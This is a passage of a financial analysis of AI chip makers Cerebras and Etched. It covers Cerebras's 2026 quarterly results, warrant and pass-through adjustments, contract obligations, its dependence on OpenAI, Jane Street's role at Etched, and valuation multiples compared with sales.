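Cerebras authorised a second warrant in 2026, for 2.7 million shares at $100 each. The holder is perhaps Amazon, which signed its agreement in March. Warrants reduced Cerebras's hardware revenue by $28 million in the second quarter. OpenAI rents capacity from Cerebras's cloud, so a hardware customer appears to hold a warrant too. At the 4 December share price, exercising the second warrant would have gained its holder only about $14 million.

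### Cerebras's results in 2026

The table shows Cerebras's quarterly results in millions of dollars. Most first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in the August filing minus the second-quarter figures, and they agree with the revenue in the first-quarter release from Cerebras (2026). The third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St., Wheatley and Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

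| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Minus pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Plus warrant reductions | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Core revenue from cloud and other services | 79.8 | 127.7 | 144.9 |
| Core revenue from hardware | 111.6 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| GAAP gross margin | 44.6% | 14.2% | 20% |
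| Net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | about 160 |

Pass-through revenue is money Cerebras collects from particular customers to cover data-centre costs it pays on their behalf, with almost no profit. Core revenue leaves out this money, which lowers the figure, and adds back the warrants, which raises it. The third-quarter pass-through figure is the amount needed to reconcile the two published totals.

Cerebras's core revenue rose 10 percent from the first quarter to the second, but its GAAP revenue fell 7 percent. The two measures moved in opposite directions because Cerebras was handing over more of its shares to get business.

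Gross margins differ even more. In the second quarter, GAAP gross profit was $25.6 million, or 14.2 percent of revenue. Three adjustments turn it into a core gross profit of $85.2 million, or 40.6 percent of core revenue:

- Adding back the warrant reductions raises it by $44.3 million.
- Leaving out share-based pay for staff whose work counts as a cost of sales, and the related payroll tax, adds $15.8 million.
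- Removing pass-through revenue and costs lowers it by $0.4 million.

Warrants therefore explain about three-quarters of the gap. They took up 34 percent of core hardware revenue that quarter, which left hardware with a GAAP margin of under 2 percent. If the warrants are a real discount, Cerebras's hardware business barely covered its production costs that quarter.

Yicai compares the third quarter's 20 percent gross margin with an expected 35.7 percent, but analysts had probably forecast an adjusted figure. Applying the August adjustments to the third quarter gives a core margin of roughly 37 to 41 percent, depending on how much share-based pay belongs in the cost of sales. That is close to the 38 to 40 percent Cerebras had forecast.

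The loss figures also need careful reading. In the second quarter, $377 million of the operating loss was share-based pay, much of it for shares that employees received because the company went public. The third-quarter loss of $0.67 a share is also a GAAP figure, so it includes such costs, although Wheatley describes it as excluding them. Cerebras's core operating loss was 14 percent of core revenue, or about $32 million, which is 13 cents a share. Analysts had expected a loss of 14 cents a share, so the apparent large miss comes from comparing two different measures.

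#### The forecast for 2027

Cerebras expects core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). That would be a rise of at least a third from the third quarter, compared with 10 percent in each of the previous two quarters.

Management also expects revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Starting from the $320 million forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, revenue would have to grow about 35 percent in every quarter of 2027 and pass $1 billion in the last one. If the fourth quarter of 2026 falls well short of the forecast, the 2027 target will be very hard to reach.

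The contracts support this forecast. Claw Times reports that 15 percent of the obligations fall due in 2026 and 2027, which is about $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion. Cerebras forecasts revenue of $3.8 billion for the two years combined. Cerebras therefore needs few new customers to triple its revenue, provided it can deliver existing orders and the buyers pay. The other 85 percent falls due in 2028 or later, when OpenAI's position is much harder to foresee.

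### Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle

Cerebras would be safer if other large customers made up more of its contracts. It has agreements with Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Oracle but hasn't published a value or a number of machines for any of them. In June, management called the Amazon deal a definitive agreement to put Cerebras machines in Amazon's data centres (call transcript, MarketBeat, 2026). Wheatley notes that Cerebras gave few details about the Microsoft agreement.

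Cerebras's obligations are a rough upper limit on what its customers have promised. They rose from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $26 billion at the end of September 2026. Cerebras would also have subtracted the $584 million of sales it delivered in those nine months, so new contracts must have added about $2 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion if the $26 billion is rounded.

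That amount has to include every new commitment in the period, including those from Amazon, Oracle, Cognition and Lovable. It is more than three times the revenue Cerebras reported over the same months, so the company's other business is growing well, but it is only a tenth of the OpenAI contract. Amazon may buy much more than it has committed to, since a cloud company can start with a small order and add machines if its customers want them.

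Microsoft placed its order too late to be included in the September figure. If the order is large, the obligations should rise by well over $1 billion by the end of December, which would be the best sign so far that Cerebras can reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

### Etched's contracts and Jane Street's two roles

Etched and its investors say customers have signed contracts worth more than $1 billion. As a private company, Etched doesn't have to report remaining performance obligations, and it hasn't said how many customers signed, how long the contracts run or what deposits it holds. A contract that lets the buyer cancel if the machines miss a performance target is worth much less than one with fixed payments.

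Jane Street is the only customer Etched has named as having a rack. It is also Etched's lead investor, which should cause concern by the sceptics' arithmetic. Etched's $21 billion valuation is 21 times its contracts. If the valuation rose in proportion to contracts, an investor with a little under 5 percent of the company could break even on paper by ordering machines it didn't need.

The first rack probably cost too little for that explanation. At the 110 kilowatts per rack and $30 million per megawatt assumed earlier, it would cost about $3.3 million. Jane Street probably put in far more than that as lead investor, and a trading firm wouldn't risk so much to make a $3 million order look good. More likely, Jane Street used the rack to decide whether to invest. In that case, its investment is fairly good evidence about the hardware, because few other investors could have tested it on their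 own work.

The suspicion is more reasonable for the full $1 billion. Three other trading firms among Etched's backers could also use its machines. If shareholders signed most of the contracts, Etched would have shown only that its existing backers were willing to order. The data-centre startup Marlowe may be another buyer, but it has raised only $277 million and would need more for a large order.

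Etched could answer much of this question by publishing the percentage of its contracts signed by customers who own none of its stock. A large prepaid order from such a customer would be even more convincing.

### Valuations compared with sales

On 4 December Cerebras was worth about $25.5 billion counting only its existing shares, or about $32 billion counting the 305 million shares used to value it at its public offering. The larger count appears to include shares people may still receive, since the shares and rights listed in the prospectus, including OpenAI's warrant, add up to about 312 million. The larger count is better for judging the price, because holders can exercise most of these rights for very little money.

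| Company and date | Valuation | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, February 2026 | $23 billion | 2025 revenue of $510 million | 45 |
| Cerebras, May 2026 offer price | $56.4 billion | 2025 revenue of $510 million | 111 |
| Cerebras, 4 December 2026 | $32 billion | 2026 core revenue forecast of $950 million | 34 |
| Cerebras, 4 December 2026 | $32 billion | 2027 forecast of $2.85 billion | 11 |
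| Etched, August 2026 | $21 billion | signed contracts of $1 billion | 21 |

The multiple of 11 is close to Prior's figure of about 12 times forward sales, and well below the average of 32 times sales since the company went public. Much of the excess that sceptics complained about in May has therefore gone. The 11 analysts Prior counts still have an average price target of $210.18, about twice the market price.

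Etched's multiple is not comparable with the others because it is based on contracts, which can take years to turn into revenue. If Etched delivered its $1 billion in contracts evenly over two years, its yearly sales would be $500 million and its multiple would be 42.

#### The sales needed to justify today's prices

A reasonable multiple of sales depends on how much of those sales a company keeps as profit. If a chip company eventually earned 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a valuation of 10 times sales would be 50 times profit, which makes sense only if fast growth continues. Five times sales would be 25 times profit, which is more usual for a successful, mature company.

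Investors also expect a return for waiting. If they want 15 percent a year, a company has to be worth 1.75 times as much after four years. The last column of the table shows the yearly sales each company would need in late 2030 to justify that value at a price of five times sales.

| Company | Value now | Sales needed now at 10 times sales | Sales needed now at 5 times sales | Sales needed in 2030 at 5 times sales |
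|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $32 billion | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Etched | $21 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion | $7.3 billion |

Both companies would need somewhat more if they issued new shares in the meantime. Cerebras is likely to do so, as it expects to use up about $3 billion in cash over 2026 and 2027, according to Sacra.

Analysts expect Cerebras to pass its mark easily. Kansal (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, reported a consensus forecast of $19.7 billion in revenue by 2030. At five times sales, that would make the company worth about $98 billion. If the shares would be worthless should the forecast fail, a buyer who wants a 15 percent annual return would pay today's $32 billion only if the forecast had at least a 57 percent chance of coming true. The shares would surely be worth something even then, so buyers can accept lower odds. But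 they still need OpenAI to keep paying and sales to other customers to grow a great deal by the end of the decade.

Etched's investors are relying on much less evidence than Cerebras's. Cerebras had $510 million in revenue the year before investors valued it at $23 billion, while Etched was valued at $21 billion less than a month after its first rack arrived. To justify that price on these assumptions, Etched's annual sales would have to reach about seven times its total orders so far by 2030.
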